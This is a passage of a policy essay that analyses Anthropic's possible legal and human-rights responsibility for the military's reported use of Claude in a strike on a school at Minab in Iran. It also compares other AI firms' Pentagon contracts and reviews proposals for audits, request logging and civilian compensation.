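A supplier's criminal risk comes from complicity, also called aiding and abetting. A prosecutor would have to prove that someone committed a crime, that the supplier's help had a substantial effect on it, and that the supplier knew it was helping. The International Criminal Court's treaty is stricter on the last point and requires that the supplier acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime. That court can try people but not companies, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

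In the classic case on a supplier's knowledge, a British military court in 1946 convicted the owner of a firm that had sold poison gas to the SS, and his deputy, because they knew the SS was using it to kill people. The court acquitted a technician who had no influence over the sales. Anthropic's situation is very different because it sold a general-purpose product to a government with many lawful uses for it.

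Four campaigning groups have nevertheless argued that the Pentagon was using Claude to commit war crimes in Iran, and that this exposed Anthropic and its officers to prosecution at home, abroad and possibly in international courts. They made the argument in a brief filed on 13 March in Anthropic's California lawsuit, in support of neither side. Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026) summarises the brief. A prosecution over Minab would fail at present, because there is no public proof that Claude contributed to the strike, let alone that anyone at Anthropic knew it would. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), from a blog on international criminal law, describes this as an accountability gap, in which responsibility remains formally human but privately designed systems shape the decision earlier on.

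### What companies are expected to do

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set a higher standard for companies than criminal law does. They are not binding, but they are the usual basis for judging a company's conduct. Under them, a company should look for ways its business might harm people, act on what it finds, check whether that worked and report on it. It should take extra care in armed conflict because the harm can be so severe.

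What a company must do about a harm depends on its connection to it:

| Connection | What it might mean at Minab | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It caused the harm | Not plausible for Anthropic, since the military carried out the strike | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributed to the harm | Claude gave bad advice about the building, somebody relied on it, and Anthropic had neglected a foreseeable risk | Stop contributing, help to provide a remedy, and press others to act |
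| Its product is linked to the harm | Claude played some part in preparing the strike, but through no failing of Anthropic's | Use its influence over the customer, and consider leaving if that fails |

If Claude played no part in the strike, none of the three applies to Minab, but Anthropic would still have a duty to look for risks in the rest of the campaign.

Anthropic had some influence, since the Pentagon valued Claude enough to allow six months for replacing it. Anthropic used that influence to defend the red lines, and it could also have asked for rules on verifying targets. But the Pentagon punished it for holding out over two restrictions, so asking for a third might have achieved nothing.

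Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), which many organisations and individuals signed in June, draws a stricter lesson from that dispute. The signatories argue that companies may have little control after signing a military contract, so they must assess the danger beforehand and refuse the contract if they can't reduce it. By that standard, Anthropic's main decision came well before the war, when it agreed to supply a model whose use it could not see.

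### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Ignorance is a good defence to a charge of complicity but a poor one under the Guiding Principles, which expect a company to find out. Even in criminal law, American courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if he believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this, and it really could not see how its models were used on classified networks.

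Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse with time, because anyone who keeps supplying a product after a warning can't rely on what they didn't know before it. On the morning of 28 February, Anthropic could not have known that anyone was about to hit a school. By 30 April, when Chang asked, the strike had been world news for two months, along with speculation about Claude, so the company had had time to make enquiries.

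In March, IHRB suggested that Anthropic explain how the military had used its systems and what safeguards were in place. If the use had taken place without Anthropic's knowledge, IHRB said, the company should investigate and publish the results "as Microsoft has recently done". IHRB probably meant Microsoft's 2025 review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud services. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records without reading the customer's data, and it then cut off some services to one unit. Anthropic has less information to draw on than Microsoft did, since it doesn't run the networks on which the military uses Claude. But it has engineers who supported the military, contacts at Palantir and its own contracts, and it could have published what it asked and who refused to answer.

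Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their human rights policies on military AI. Only OpenAI had replied when Amnesty published the joint statement on 16 June.

Anthropic has accepted a broader duty elsewhere. Near the end of *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Chang asked what the company owed to people whose lives AI upends. One of the siblings, probably Daniela Amodei, answered that developers are responsible for thinking through what could go wrong and, if problems occur, for asking "what is our role in helping to fix them?" The conversation was about jobs and social harm, but Dario Amodei would have given a better answer about Minab if he had applied the same principle.

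### What other companies accepted

Most of Anthropic's competitors accepted looser terms. OpenAI agreed to "all lawful use", the wording Anthropic had refused. After a backlash, its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". According to IHRB, the revised terms rule out domestic mass surveillance, the use of AI to direct autonomous weapons, and automated decisions with serious consequences for people, such as those in a social credit system. This list is at least as long as Anthropic's, but OpenAI also admitted that it could not control how the government would use its technology.

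Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. More than 560 Google employees had asked the company to refuse classified military work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and the start-up Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later. According to DW, the Pentagon described the permitted use as "lawful operational use", and the deals did not include Anthropic.

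The word "lawful" limits a customer only if someone else can say what it means. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) raised this concern two days before the war, because of how the Trump administration interprets its duties under international law. Anthropic's terms were stricter than "any lawful use", but none of these companies' reported terms would have prevented the use of a language model to find targets. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey argue that red lines of this kind set a "remarkably low bar" and draw attention away from the targeting tools the companies are already building.

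Another supplier may have been involved in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey write that the Maven Smart System has included Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and that Grok reportedly generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets that the military engaged within 96 hours. The total looks wrong, since US forces had hit only 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the claim about Grok conflicts with CSIS's account that Claude powered all of Maven's language features until the spring. If the claim is even partly true, people who assume that any language model used in the campaign was Claude may be blaming the wrong company.

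### Proposals for change

The joint statement calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for targeting altogether. It rejects a human in the loop as a solution, arguing that no technical or procedural fix currently works. Ending supply would remove the supplier's problem, but it would also rule out software that checks a target list for schools, and the military made deadly mistakes with older methods.

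Shoker and Dorsey would allow such systems if states first proved that they worked. They want tests of the whole arrangement, including the model, the data, the staff and the pace of operations, because a model that does well on an ordinary benchmark may do badly when people have seconds to judge its output. Independent auditors would then examine the software and how people use it. Shoker and Dorsey write that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover military targeting or the law of war. An Illinois bill, SB315, would make companies evaluate "catastrophic risks", but such frameworks have usually left out software that supports military decisions.

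Rutter proposes a permanent panel of technologists, commanders, lawyers and members of Congress to set binding standards for human control and for audits before the military uses AI in combat. He accuses Amodei of calling for government action on jobs but not on military AI. That is unfair, because Amodei said in February, as Fortune reported, that Congress must ultimately set the guardrails. But Amodei was talking about the uses he wanted to restrict, and a law covering only those uses would not have affected the Minab strike.

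The Pentagon could agree to smaller changes in a contract. It could notify a supplier when an inquiry examines its model and let cleared company staff see the relevant part of the inquiry. Aircraft manufacturers normally help investigate crashes, even though they don't choose the routes. The military could also log each request to the model, the answer, the documents behind it and what the analyst did next, and give an independent inspector access to the log. The log would not always prove that someone had relied on an answer, but investigators could use it to check whether anyone had asked Claude about the school. Neither arrangement would give Anthropic a veto over operations, so Amodei could have asked for both without giving up his argument from deference.

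None of these measures would do much for the families in Minab. Crootof has long argued for a system that compensates civilians for accidents in war without requiring them to prove a crime or a breach of international law. Such a system would also give governments a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.
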